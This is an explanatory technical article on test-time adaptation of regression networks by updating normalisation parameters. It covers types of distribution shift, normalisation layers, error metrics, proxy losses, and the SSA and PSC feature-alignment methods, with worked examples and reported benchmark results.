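# Test-time adaptation of regression models by updating only normalisation parameters, and its risks

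## What does it mean to adapt a regression model after deployment?

Test-time adaptation (TTA) means changing a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, using only the inputs it receives. Developers train a model on examples with known correct answers, but in use it often receives data unlike those examples, such as data from a new camera or another hospital, and its accuracy falls. The new data comes without correct answers, so ordinary retraining isn't possible. Instead, a TTA method uses the inputs to compute a quantity that should fall when errors fall, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to lower that quantity.

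Most research on test-time adaptation deals with classifiers, which pick one of a fixed set of categories. A regression model instead outputs a number, such as a house price, the angle of a head or a person's age. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate age from a photograph, using UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with ages. They then ran it on photographs degraded with 13 kinds of corruption, each at the highest of five severity levels. Its estimates were off by an average of 32 years under Gaussian noise, the random speckle of a poor sensor, and by about 8 years under an elastic warp of the image.

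The labelled photographs are the *source data*, and the network trained on them is the *source model*. The noisy, unlabelled photographs that arrive later are the *target data*. A *frozen model* is a source model used without adaptation, and it is the baseline that any adaptation has to beat.

### How the data can change

The joint distribution of a photograph $x$ and the person's true age $y$ factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) names the kinds of shift according to which factor changes.

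In *covariate shift*, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ does not. The noisy camera is the standard case: the pictures look different, but a given picture still corresponds to the same age. Adachi and colleagues assume this kind of shift throughout. Even under this assumption, an adapted model may not be able to do as well as before, because heavy noise can wipe out the wrinkles that a network relies on. When they fine-tuned the network on the noisy photographs with the true ages supplied, its error was still 8.4 years, compared with 2.6 for pixelated photographs. Some of that error probably comes from information that the noise destroyed, which no adaptation can recover.

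In *label shift*, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x\mid y)$ does not. If a good camera is moved from a university to a retirement home, old faces become common, but a 70-year-old looks the same as before. Work on regression usually calls this *target shift*, where "target" means the output, not the target data. It arises naturally when the output causes the input, as age shapes a face. *ReTaSA* (2024) includes this case in its treatment of continuous outputs. With categories, correcting for label shift takes one number per category, the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. With a continuous output, that ratio becomes an unknown function. Estimating it means solving an ill-posed integral equation, whose solution can change greatly with small errors in the data. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) addresses this problem. Methods that correct for label shift this way use the ratio to reweight labelled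 source data, which is no longer available in TTA.

Label shift also changes $p(x)$, which causes a problem for TTA. An age-estimation model may receive many lined faces because it is used in a retirement home or because the camera roughens skin texture. It should predict older ages in the first case and correct for the texture in the second, but unlabelled photographs may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

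In *concept shift*, $p(y\mid x)$ changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. For example, the network might be deployed in a country where people smoke less and get less sun, so that a face it predicts to be 50 usually belongs to someone who is 58. If the photographs as a whole look as they did in training, the unlabelled stream contains no information about the change, so no TTA method can respond to it. Adachi and colleagues list changes in $p(y\mid x)$ as a limitation of their method. Xiao and Snoek find that the large majority of TTA methods address covariate shift, and a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, covers only covariate shift.

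Real deployments don't fit these labels neatly, and the labels overlap. For example, adding noise to photographs of an unchanged population also fits a fourth type, *conditional shift*, in which $p(y)$ stays the same and $p(x\mid y)$ changes.

### The setting in symbols

A regression network of the usual kind splits into a *feature extractor* $g_\phi$, which turns a photograph into a vector $z$ of $D$ numbers (its features), and a linear output layer:

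$$z = g_\phi(x), \qquad \hat y = w\cdot z + b.$$

Here $\phi$, $w$ and $b$ are the parameters and $\hat y$ is the predicted age. The age network is a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and $D$ is 2048. After deployment, photographs arrive in batches $B_1, B_2, \dots$; Adachi and colleagues used 64 per batch. For each batch the method computes the features, evaluates a *proxy loss* $L$ on them, and takes one or a few gradient steps, small changes to the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

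$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \eta\,\nabla_\phi L(\phi_t; B_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The proxy loss replaces the prediction error, which cannot be computed without labels. Adachi and colleagues used *feature alignment*, in which the proxy loss measures how far the mean and variance of the batch's features are from values recorded on the source data. The output layer and nearly all of $\phi$ stay fixed. Only the scales and shifts inside the normalisation layers change, a restriction they took from *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), a method for classifiers.

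Wang and colleagues' method uses only the model and the target data. Feature alignment also needs the recorded means and variances to be supplied with the model, but not the source photographs.

### When the updates happen

Published scores depend on when the updates happen relative to the predictions. Under the *adapt-then-evaluate* protocol, also known as offline adaptation, the method updates the model on the whole target set before making the predictions that are scored. Adachi and colleagues report their main results this way, with one pass for updates and another for scoring. This protocol suits an archive of photographs but not a machine that must answer immediately, because the prediction for the first photograph depends on the last one.

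*Online* adaptation alternates between predicting and updating, and carries the parameters forward from batch to batch. Tent predicts on each batch before updating, so each update benefits only later batches. Running the batch through the network again after the update would fix this, but takes more computation. Maharana and colleagues describe a harder version, continual TTA, in which the target data change over time, from snow to rain to night. The model isn't told when the data change, and its parameters are never reset.

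*Reset* adaptation discards the update after each prediction. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, took ten gradient steps on randomly altered copies of a single test image, made a prediction, and then restored the original parameters. A bad input can therefore spoil only its own prediction, and drift cannot build up, but the model also gains nothing from earlier inputs. In a second version, they kept the updated parameters and took one step per image, and accuracy on heavily corrupted photographs was still rising towards the end of 50,000 images. Their network was a classifier, however, and each stream contained one kind of corruption with the images shuffled, which is about the most favourable condition for carrying parameters forward.

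Tent's classification error on ImageNet-C, a large benchmark of corrupted photographs, was modestly lower under the offline protocol (42.3%) than under the online protocol (44.0%).

Two related approaches use similar terms. In *test-time training*, Sun and colleagues' method, the source model learns a side task alongside its main one, recognising whether an image is upright, sideways or upside down. After deployment it continues training on the side task, which needs no human labels. A developer who has only a finished model cannot use this method. *Source-free domain adaptation* starts from a finished model but stores the whole target set and goes over it many times, sometimes training extra models. Adachi and colleagues distinguish TTA from both approaches on these grounds.

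Other papers classify these methods differently. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, count source-free domain adaptation as a form of test-time adaptation. Su, Xu and Jia (2022), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, object that researchers often compare methods that work under different assumptions. They propose grouping methods by whether they alter source training and whether a prediction may depend on inputs that arrive later. The adapt-then-evaluate scores in the regression literature come from a setting where predictions may depend on later inputs, which a live system could not reproduce.

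### Normalisation layers

Deep networks contain layers that rescale features to a standard range before passing them on. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, write the common kinds with one formula. For a feature value $x_i$,

$$\mu_i=\frac1m\sum_{k\in S_i}x_k,\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{k\in S_i}(x_k-\mu_i)^2+\epsilon},$$

$$\hat x_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad o_i=\gamma\,\hat x_i+\beta.$$

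The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The output $o_i$ uses a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, called the *affine parameters*. The network learns one pair of these per feature during training. In image networks, this means one pair per channel, which is a feature computed at every position in the picture. Types of normalisation layer differ in $S_i$, the set of $m$ values that share a mean and a variance.

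**Batch normalisation (BN)** takes $S_i$ to be all values of the same channel across the whole batch. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) uses the batch's own mean and variance during training, but fixed averages from the training data afterwards, so that each prediction depends only on its own input. Those averages no longer match the data from a new camera, so Tent replaces them with statistics from the target batch. This requires reasonably large batches. Even in ordinary training on ImageNet, Wu and He found that a BN classifier's error rose from 23.6% with 32 images per processor to 34.7% with two.

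In **layer normalisation (LN)**, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), *Layer Normalization*, $S_i$ is all the features of a single example. In a transformer, which splits its input into pieces called tokens, $S_i$ is the features of a single token. An LN layer performs the same computation in training and in use, stores no averages, and works with a batch of one.

**Group normalisation (GN)** splits each example's channels into $G$ groups (32 by default) and standardises each group separately. With $G=1$, it becomes LN.

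Suppose one photograph has the features (1, 2, 3, 6) at some LN layer. Their mean is 3 and the deviations from it are (−2, −1, 0, 3). The squared deviations add up to 14, so the variance is 14/4 = 3.5 and $\sigma$ is about 1.87. Standardising gives about (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). With scales (1, 1, 1, 0.5) and shifts (0, 0, 0.2, 0), the layer outputs (−1.07, −0.53, 0.20, 0.80). BN would have compared the 6 with the fourth feature of the other photographs in the batch instead of with the 1, 2 and 3.

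Multiplying all four inputs by ten, or adding 100 to each, leaves the LN output unchanged (ignoring $\epsilon$). LN therefore removes a camera effect that scales or shifts every feature equally, without any adaptation. It does not remove uneven changes. For example, if noise pushes the last feature from 6 to 10, the mean becomes 4, the variance becomes 12.5, and the standardised vector becomes (−0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70). All four values change although only one input did. TTA can adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to compensate, but the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ apply to every photograph in the batch, so they are best at correcting effects of the noise that all the photographs share.

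### Measuring the error

For $N$ photographs with true ages $y_i$, predictions $\hat y_i$ and mean true age $\bar y$, the usual measures are the mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE) and $R^2$:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_i|\hat y_i-y_i|,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2},$$

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

MAE and RMSE are measured in years, and RMSE gives more weight to large errors. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always outputs the mean.

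For three people aged 20, 40 and 60, predictions of 30, 40 and 50 give an MAE of 6.7, an RMSE of 8.2 and an $R^2$ of 0.75. Predictions of 40, 60 and 80 put everyone in the right order, but each is 20 years too high, and $R^2$ drops to −0.5. Predicting 40 for everybody gives a higher $R^2$ of 0. This matters for reading TTA results because the frozen age network had an $R^2$ of −2.54 under Gaussian noise. A *collapsed* model, which gives nearly the same output for every face, would have beaten that baseline as long as its output was near the average age.

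$R^2$ also depends on how much the ages of the people in the photographs vary. A typical error of six years can give a respectable $R^2$ across a whole population but a negative one in a school, where ages vary little. Label shift can therefore change $R^2$ even when the size of the errors stays the same.

By this measure, the choice of protocol made little difference to Adachi and colleagues' method. Averaged over the 13 corruptions of the face photographs, it scored 0.731 when it adapted first and predicted afterwards, and 0.721 online.

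### Why regression came late

Test-time adaptation (TTA) was developed mainly for image classifiers. Xiao and Snoek, whose survey covers more than 400 papers, date the field to about 2020, beginning with Tent and the work of Sun and colleagues. A few specialised methods followed for tasks such as depth estimation, but Adachi and colleagues found no TTA baselines designed for ordinary regression models and had to modify classifier methods for their comparison. Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression*, still call progress in image regression limited.

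Both regression papers also borrow a test problem from classification, in which a network trained on photographed house numbers must read handwritten digits. Here the network predicts the digit's value as a number. Adachi and colleagues also carry over the layer type, using networks with BN in their main experiments and testing LN in one additional experiment, with a vision transformer on the digit task.

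Much of the delay is due to the difference in outputs. Tent lowers the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, which makes the classifier more confident. An ordinary regression network outputs a single number without probabilities, so it has no entropy for Tent to minimise.

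## What can a regression model learn from without labels?

Tent's proxy loss is the entropy of the probabilities $p_c$ that a classifier gives to the categories $c$:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c .$$

Classifiers usually make fewer mistakes where the entropy of their predicted probabilities is low, so entropy is a rough proxy for the error. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three categories have an entropy of 1.03, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. Maharana and colleagues describe entropy as the foundation of most methods for continual test-time adaptation.

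Entropy is only loosely connected to accuracy, even for classifiers. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), two runs of an entropy-based method on zoom-blurred images differed only in their random seed. One ended with an entropy of 0.241 and 34.6% accuracy, and the other with an entropy of 0.247 and 45.1% accuracy.

### Why a single number has no entropy

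A network that estimates age might output 47. A larger number would mean an older person and wouldn't show how confident the network is. *Gaze360* (2019) estimates where a person is looking. Its outputs are angles, which don't show confidence either, so it uses labelled images to train its network to output error bounds as well.

Upadhyay (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Test-Time Training (UT3) for Efficient On-the-fly Domain Adaptive Dense Regression*, describes the usual way to add such information. The network outputs an estimate $\hat y$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$, which together define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for the answer. Training on labelled data minimises

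$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\hat\sigma^2 .$$

The entropy of a Gaussian, $\frac12\log(2\pi e\,\hat\sigma^2)$, does not depend on the estimate $\hat y$, so minimising it would shrink the predicted uncertainty without directly moving the estimate towards the truth. Upadhyay's network estimates the distance to every point in a video frame and uses uncertainty to choose which frames to train on. It trains by reconstructing hidden parts of a frame. This requires an extra output branch, which makes the method a form of test-time training.

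### Agreement between altered copies

*MEMO* (2021), a method for classifiers, makes several altered copies of one image, averages the predicted probabilities over the copies, and minimises the entropy of the average. That entropy is low only if the network gives every copy the same confident answer. Ordinary regression models don't output a confidence, but their predictions for the copies can still agree. Adachi and colleagues therefore built a regression version, *variance minimisation*, which makes 32 copies of each input and minimises the variance of the 32 predictions.

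On the digit task, where correct answers run from 0 to 9, the adapted network's predictions were off by 75.8 on average, and its $R^2$ was −685. A network that gives the same output for every input has zero variance in its outputs, so the loss is the same whether that constant is correct or wrong.

Agreement also requires alterations that leave the correct answer unchanged. Rotating a photograph of a cat doesn't change the label "cat", but rotating a photograph of a head changes the head angle. For this reason, *Domain-Adaptive Full-Face Gaze Estimation via Novel-View-Synthesis and Feature Disentanglement* (2023) uses only one geometric alteration, mirroring, and corrects for its effect on the answer.

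Mirroring a face leaves the vertical angle of the gaze (pitch) alone and reverses the sign of the horizontal angle (yaw). Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Personalization with Meta Prompt for Gaze Estimation*, turned this into a proxy loss. If the network predicts pitch $p$ and yaw $q$ for a photograph, and $p'$ and $q'$ for its mirror image, the loss is

$$L_{\text{sym}}=\tfrac12\big(|p-p'|+|q+q'|\big).$$

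With equal pitches and yaws of 10° and −14°, the loss is 2. It falls to zero if the yaws become 12° and −12°, but also if both become 0°. *Gaze360* used a similar loss and warned that, on its own, it can make predictions collapse to the line of symmetry, so it was combined with labelled source images. The loss also misses some errors. If both pitch predictions are 5° too high, they still agree, and the loss does not change.

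Even so, the symmetry loss helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which adapted a ResNet-18 to individual people using five unlabelled photographs of each. The researchers kept the network's own parameters fixed and adjusted only a small set of added ones, which replace the zeros that normally pad the edges of its feature maps. Across four pairings of source and target datasets, the average error fell by 1.1 to 2.4 degrees, from starting values between 7.3 and 8.2 degrees.

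Liu and colleagues still doubted that lowering a label-free loss reliably lowers the true error, so they added a preparatory stage to link the two. On labelled source photographs, they took one step to lower the symmetry loss, measured the true gaze error, and adjusted the starting values of the added parameters to reduce that error. They repeated this many times to find starting values from which a step on the symmetry loss tends to reduce the true error. This stage cut the error by a further 0.06 to 0.7 degrees. It needs labelled source data before deployment, so someone who receives only a finished model cannot use it.

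The same loss seriously reduced accuracy, giving errors of 12 to 27 degrees, when Liu and colleagues put adjustable padding in all 17 convolutional layers instead of the first nine. They suggest that changes in the last layer altered the features so much that the fixed output layer could no longer make accurate predictions from them.

### A slowly moving teacher

Another approach lets a model produce its own labels. *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017) keeps two copies of a network, a student that learns by gradient steps and a teacher whose parameters are a running average of the student's:

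$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}},$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1, for example 0.99. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, which tend to be steadier than its own. The method was designed for training sets in which some examples have labels. Without good targets, it runs into *confirmation bias*, in which a model learns from its own mistakes and becomes harder to correct.

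*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) applied the teacher to deployed models on four classification tasks and one segmentation task (labelling every pixel with a category). When the source model's confidence is low, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies of the image. The method also resets a small random share of the weights to their source values during adaptation. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compared 32 copies with one and found almost the same accuracy on two large image benchmarks, so the extra 31 passes through the network may improve accuracy very little.

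A regression student can match its teacher by minimising the squared difference between their predictions. But the teacher provides no confidence value for judging which targets are reliable, and if it starts as a copy of the source model, it has the source model's errors. If noise makes both copies overestimate everyone's age by 30 years, their predictions are identical and the student learns nothing.

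*Generalizing Gaze Estimation with Outlier-guided Collaborative Adaptation* (2021) used time-averaged teachers for gaze estimation, with a group of pre-trained networks and some source images. Liu and colleagues tested a version with ten networks and no source images. It reduced the average error by 0.02 to 1.1 degrees, depending on the datasets, but their own method reduced it more in every case. According to *An active-learning framework for real-time depth perception from monocular vision streams* (2026), teacher-generated labels do not transfer naturally to continuous depth estimates.

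A developer who can collect target data first can also use the method in *Target-agnostic Source-free Domain Adaptation for Regression Tasks* (2023). It estimates the distribution of correct answers in the target data, then uses that distribution to replace predictions the model is uncertain about. This is source-free domain adaptation rather than test-time adaptation.

### Aligning features

Feature alignment compares the mean and variance of each feature in a target batch with the values the developer recorded on the source data, and it doesn't use the predictions.

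The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of one probability distribution's density to another's, taken over draws from the first. Adachi and colleagues chose it partly because it appears in a theoretical upper bound on target error. The calculation uses a *diagonal* Gaussian, which treats each feature as a separate Gaussian and ignores the covariances between features.

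Take one feature $z$ with source mean $\mu_s$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$, and batch mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The log of the ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac12\left[\log\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_s^2}-\frac{(z-\mu_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2}+\frac{(z-\mu_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

Over draws from the source distribution, $(z-\mu_s)^2$ averages $\sigma_s^2$, and $(z-\mu_t)^2$ averages $\sigma_s^2+(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2$. The divergence from source to target is therefore

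$$\frac12\left[\log\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_s^2}+\frac{\sigma_s^2+(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2}-1\right].$$

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the method also computes it from target to source and adds the two. The logarithms cancel. Writing $\delta=\mu_t-\mu_s$ for the displacement of the mean, the loss for this feature is

$$J=\frac12\left[\frac{\sigma_s^2+\delta^2}{\sigma_t^2}+\frac{\sigma_t^2+\delta^2}{\sigma_s^2}-2\right].$$

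The loss is zero only when the means and variances both match. The total loss is the sum of $J$ over all features.

Matching statistics does not guarantee correct predictions, because the statistics describe a batch and not the individuals in it. If a model predicts ages of 60, 40 and 20 for three people aged 20, 40 and 60, the mean and variance of the predictions are correct but $R^2$ is −3. Feature alignment relies on the source model's features still ordering people roughly correctly after a shift that moved or rescaled those features together.

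### Why plain alignment fails on regression features

Both variances appear in denominators, so a feature that hardly varies can dominate the loss. If the source and batch variances both equal $v$, the loss simplifies to $\delta^2/v$. For a feature with variance 1 whose mean has moved by 0.5, a large shift, the loss is 0.25. For a nearly constant feature with variance 0.000001 whose mean has moved by 0.01, it is 0.0001/0.000001 = 100, which is 400 times as large, although the movement may have no effect on the prediction. The imbalance is worse for the updates, because the slope of the loss with respect to the mean, $2\delta/v$, is 1 for the first feature and 20,000 for the second.

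Adachi and colleagues found that regression networks have many such features. They counted the features that varied at all on the source data and the dimensions that the features spanned (the rank of their covariance matrix). For comparison, they divided the correct answers into categories and trained classifiers to predict the categories.

| Source data | Features | Varying, regression | Dimensions spanned, regression | Varying, classification | Dimensions spanned, classification |
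|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2,048 | 353 | 14 | 1,946 | 64 |
| UTKFace (age) | 2,048 | 2,041 | 76 | 2,048 | 1,471 |
| Biwi Kinect (head angle, average) | 2,048 | 713 | 34.5 | 2,048 | 277 |
| California Housing (price) | 100 | 45 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

In the network that reads house numbers, 1,695 of the 2,048 features are constant. The features are outputs of a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a feature whose input is always negative is always zero. The 353 features that vary span only 14 dimensions, so they are largely combinations of one another. Plain alignment of all the features diverged on this network and on the housing one. It worked well on the age network, where nearly all the features vary, and reached an average $R^2$ of 0.705.

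According to *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024), a regression network's final features shrink towards as many dimensions as the network has outputs, which is a single line for a network that outputs one number. The effect disappears without regularisation, the penalty on large parameters that most training includes. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same structure in layers below the last one. Adachi and colleagues trained their networks with such a penalty, but the collapse was incomplete because the features still occupied 14 dimensions instead of one. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that strongly compressed networks had high test error on five robotic locomotion tasks.

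### Significant-Subspace Alignment

Adachi and colleagues' remedy, Significant-Subspace Alignment (SSA), aligns features only along directions in which the source features vary. The developer prepares it once, using the source data:

1. Compute the mean $\mu_s$ of the source feature vectors and their covariance matrix.
2. Find the principal components, the perpendicular directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$ along which the source features vary most, and the variance $\lambda_d$ along each. Keep the top $K$, which is 100 by default.
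3. Give each direction a weight $\alpha_d=1+|w\cdot v_d|$, where $w$ is the weight vector of the output layer.

The weight on each direction $v_d$ comes from the output formula $\hat y=w\cdot z+b$. Moving a feature vector one unit along $v_d$ changes the prediction by $w\cdot v_d$, so directions with a larger effect count for more. The 1 in the weight keeps directions with little effect in the loss. For 2,048 features, the developer ships about 207,000 numbers with the model and no source data.

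After deployment, SSA subtracts $\mu_s$ from each target feature vector in a batch and projects the result onto the $K$ directions. It then computes the batch mean $\tilde\mu_d$ and variance $\tilde\sigma_d^2$ along each one. The source mean along every direction is now zero, so the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{SSA}}=\frac12\sum_{d=1}^{K}\alpha_d\left[\frac{\tilde\mu_d^2+\lambda_d}{\tilde\sigma_d^2}+\frac{\tilde\mu_d^2+\tilde\sigma_d^2}{\lambda_d}-2\right].$$

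Suppose the source variance along one direction is 4, and a batch has mean 1 and variance 1. Before weighting, the term is ½ × [(1 + 4)/1 + (1 + 1)/4 − 2] = ½ × (5 + 0.5 − 2) = 1.75. If $w\cdot v_d$ is 0.5, the weight is 1.5 and the direction adds 2.625 to the loss. Restoring the variance to 4 would cut the unweighted term to 0.25, while moving the mean back to zero would cut it only to 1.125. Most of the loss comes from the features varying too little, which would also make the predicted ages vary too little.

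One gradient step per batch then changes the affine parameters. The stored directions and weights stay fixed.

Projection also makes the Gaussian assumption more plausible. Many raw feature values are zero because of the ReLU, but the projected features look close to bell-shaped in Adachi and colleagues' plots. They attribute this to the central limit theorem, since each projected value is a sum of many terms. The theorem needs those terms to be close to independent, which is doubtful when the features span only 14 dimensions, so the plots are better evidence for the assumption than this argument is.

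### How well SSA works

Adachi and colleagues tested SSA on four tasks. The first was the digit task, with house numbers from SVHN as source data and handwritten digits from MNIST as target data. The second was age estimation on the 13 corruptions of UTKFace. For the third, they trained networks on Biwi Kinect images of one gender to predict one of three head angles, then tested them on images of the other. For the fourth, a small network predicted California house prices, with inland areas as the source and coastal areas as the target. The image networks were ResNets, and all the networks used BN. The scores below come from the adapt-then-evaluate protocol.

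They compared SSA with classifier methods they had modified. *BN-adapt* only replaces the source statistics in the BN layers with target ones. *Feature restoration* matches histograms of each feature and of the output to those of the source data. *Prototype* replaces the weights of the output layer with a running mean of target features. *Representation subspace distance* (RSD), designed for regression when source data is available, compares the principal directions of each batch with those of the source. The last row shows networks fine-tuned on the true labels.

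| $R^2$ after adaptation | Digits | Age | Head angle | House price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.406 | −0.678 | 0.706 | 0.605 |
| BN-adapt | 0.396 | 0.654 | 0.746 | 0.318 |
| Feature restoration | 0.369 | 0.700 | −0.357 | 0.510 |
| Prototype | 0.491 | −0.830 | diverged | −0.726 |
| RSD | 0.252 | 0.701 | diverged in one test | diverged |
| Variance minimisation | −685 | −2.035 | −0.100 | not reported |
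| SSA | 0.511 | 0.731 | 0.778 | 0.639 |
| Fine-tuned with labels | 0.874 | 0.789 | 0.915 | 0.729 |

Adachi and colleagues give two average scores for the frozen age network, 0.020 and −0.678. The table uses −0.678 because it is the average of the 13 scores they list for individual corruptions. Using this lower figure makes the benefit of adaptation look larger. Low contrast and three kinds of noise pull the average down, with scores between −2.5 and −3.9, but the frozen network scored above 0.4 on five of the 13 corruptions.

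SSA is the only method in the table that beat the frozen model on all four tasks. It cut the average error in estimated age from 18.6 years to 6.8, and from 32.0 to 9.1 under Gaussian noise. But BN-adapt, which has no proxy loss, reduced the average to 8.2 years, so most of the improvement on faces came from refreshing the BN statistics. Although a network with LN has no such statistics to refresh, SSA still improved a vision transformer, which uses LN, on the digit task (from 0.658 to 0.741).

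The gains on the other tasks were smaller. On digits, SSA closed about a fifth of the gap between the frozen model and the one fine-tuned with labels. It closed about a quarter of the gap on house prices and about a third on head angles. On house prices, though, BN-adapt cut $R^2$ by almost half, while SSA raised it slightly.

The scores are a little lower in the online protocol, where early predictions come from a model that has hardly adapted. On digits, SSA scored 0.488 instead of 0.511, and Prototype scored nearly the same, 0.484. On head angles, SSA scored 0.761 instead of 0.778.

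Adachi and colleagues used SSA to adapt networks that predict all three head angles at once. When they adapted the network trained on images of women to images of men, its $R^2$ for yaw fell from 0.628 to 0.555, although pitch and roll (sideways tilt) improved slightly. When they adapted from men to women, $R^2$ for yaw rose from 0.419 to 0.540. These networks use a single alignment loss for all three outputs, so an update that improves two of them may worsen the third.

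### Which parts of SSA matter

To test the subspace's contribution, Adachi and colleagues replaced it with the 100 individual features that varied most. $R^2$ dropped to 0.333 on digits and 0.672 on head angles, both below the frozen model, and to 0.642 on faces. With the subspace but without the weights $\alpha_d$, the scores were 0.508, 0.778 and 0.728 respectively, almost the same as for full SSA. The weights add little because they mostly repeat what the choice of directions already captures. The correlation between $\lambda_d$ and $\alpha_d$ was 0.92 on faces and about 0.78 on the other two image datasets.

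The number of directions, $K$, matters more when it is far too large. On digits, the best score was 0.538, with $K=25$, and the loss became unstable or diverged when $K$ was 400 or more. The housing network has only 100 features, and its loss became unstable or diverged when $K$ was 50 or more. Its reported score of 0.639 used $K=10$. A developer can choose a sensible $K$ before deployment by counting the dimensions that the source features span.

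Adachi and colleagues also tried two distances that don't divide by a variance. The 2-Wasserstein distance adds the squared differences between the means and between the standard deviations, and the L1 distance adds the absolute differences. With the subspace in place, KL scored 0.511 on digits, against 0.425 for Wasserstein and 0.472 for L1. The order was the same on faces and head angles. Dividing by the variance makes directions of very different scale count equally, which ruins plain alignment but helps once the dead directions are gone.

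In Adachi and colleagues' experiments, a smaller gap between source and target features usually went with a smaller error, but not always. This complicates the explanation that SSA works by bringing the features closer to the source. They measured the gap as the optimal transport distance between the main components of the two sets of features, which is roughly the effort of rearranging one cloud of points into another. SSA reduced this distance from 34.2 to 6.6 on faces and from 0.199 to 0.126 on digits. On the head images the distance rose from 1.09 to 1.79, yet SSA improved all six single-angle tests.

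SSA's loss is not specific to regression. A ResNet-26 classifier trained on house numbers classified 53.8% of handwritten digits correctly when frozen, 75.7% with Tent, 80.0% with SSA and 80.7% with both.

### Predictive Spectral Calibration

SSA leaves two things unmatched. It ignores movement of the features outside the chosen subspace, and inside it, it compares the variance along each direction but not the covariance between directions. Nguyen and colleagues try to fix both in Predictive Spectral Calibration (PSC), published in March 2026. (Other work changes how the developer computes the source statistics, as in *Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* (2026).)

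Suppose the source features have variance 1 along two directions and no correlation, and the target features have the same means and variances but a correlation of 0.5. SSA's loss is zero, but if the prediction is the sum of the two values, its variance has risen from 2 to 3. PSC also checks the diagonal directions $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(v_1-v_2)/\sqrt2$, along which the variances are now 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1. This adds 0.08 and 0.25 to the loss before weighting. With the diagonals for every pair included, PSC checks $K^2$ directions in all. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the means and variances along these directions determine the full mean and covariance inside the subspace. As in SSA, directions with a larger effect on the prediction have larger weights.

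For the space outside, PSC stores one number, $\tau$, the average source variance per direction. It computes the corresponding variance $\nu$ and the mean displacement $m$ of the target batch, and adds a residual loss

$$L_{\text{res}}=\frac12\left[\frac{\|m\|^2}{D-K}\left(\frac1\tau+\frac1\nu\right)+\frac\tau\nu+\frac\nu\tau-2\right].$$

The full loss is $L_{\text{sup}}+\lambda L_{\text{res}}$, where $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the loss inside the subspace, $L_{\text{res}}$ is the loss outside it, and $\lambda$, a single setting here, is the weight on $L_{\text{res}}$. Like SSA, PSC updates only the affine parameters.

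Nguyen and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the model's average prediction can move between source and target data. If the features follow Gaussians in both blocks, and $J_{\text{total}}$ is the symmetric KL divergence summed over the inside and the outside, then

$$\big|\text{mean}_t(\hat y)-\text{mean}_s(\hat y)\big|\le\sqrt{2J_{\text{total}}}\;\sqrt{\sum_k\lambda_k(w\cdot v_k)^2+\tau\|w_\perp\|^2},$$

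where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ outside the subspace. The proof starts from the fact that the average prediction moves by the displacement along each direction times that direction's effect on the output. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the displacements from the effects, and the squared displacement, measured in source variances, is at most twice the divergence.

The last factor is the standard deviation of the predictions on source data. If predicted ages had a standard deviation of 20 years and $J_{\text{total}}$ were 0.02, the average prediction could move by at most 0.2 × 20 = 4 years. The bound does not limit the error of any one prediction, and when the target population really is older, the average prediction should rise. The bound is also looser than the training loss suggests, because $L_{\text{res}}$ divides by the number of outside directions (1,948 for 2,048 features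 and $K=100$) and $J_{\text{total}}$ does not.

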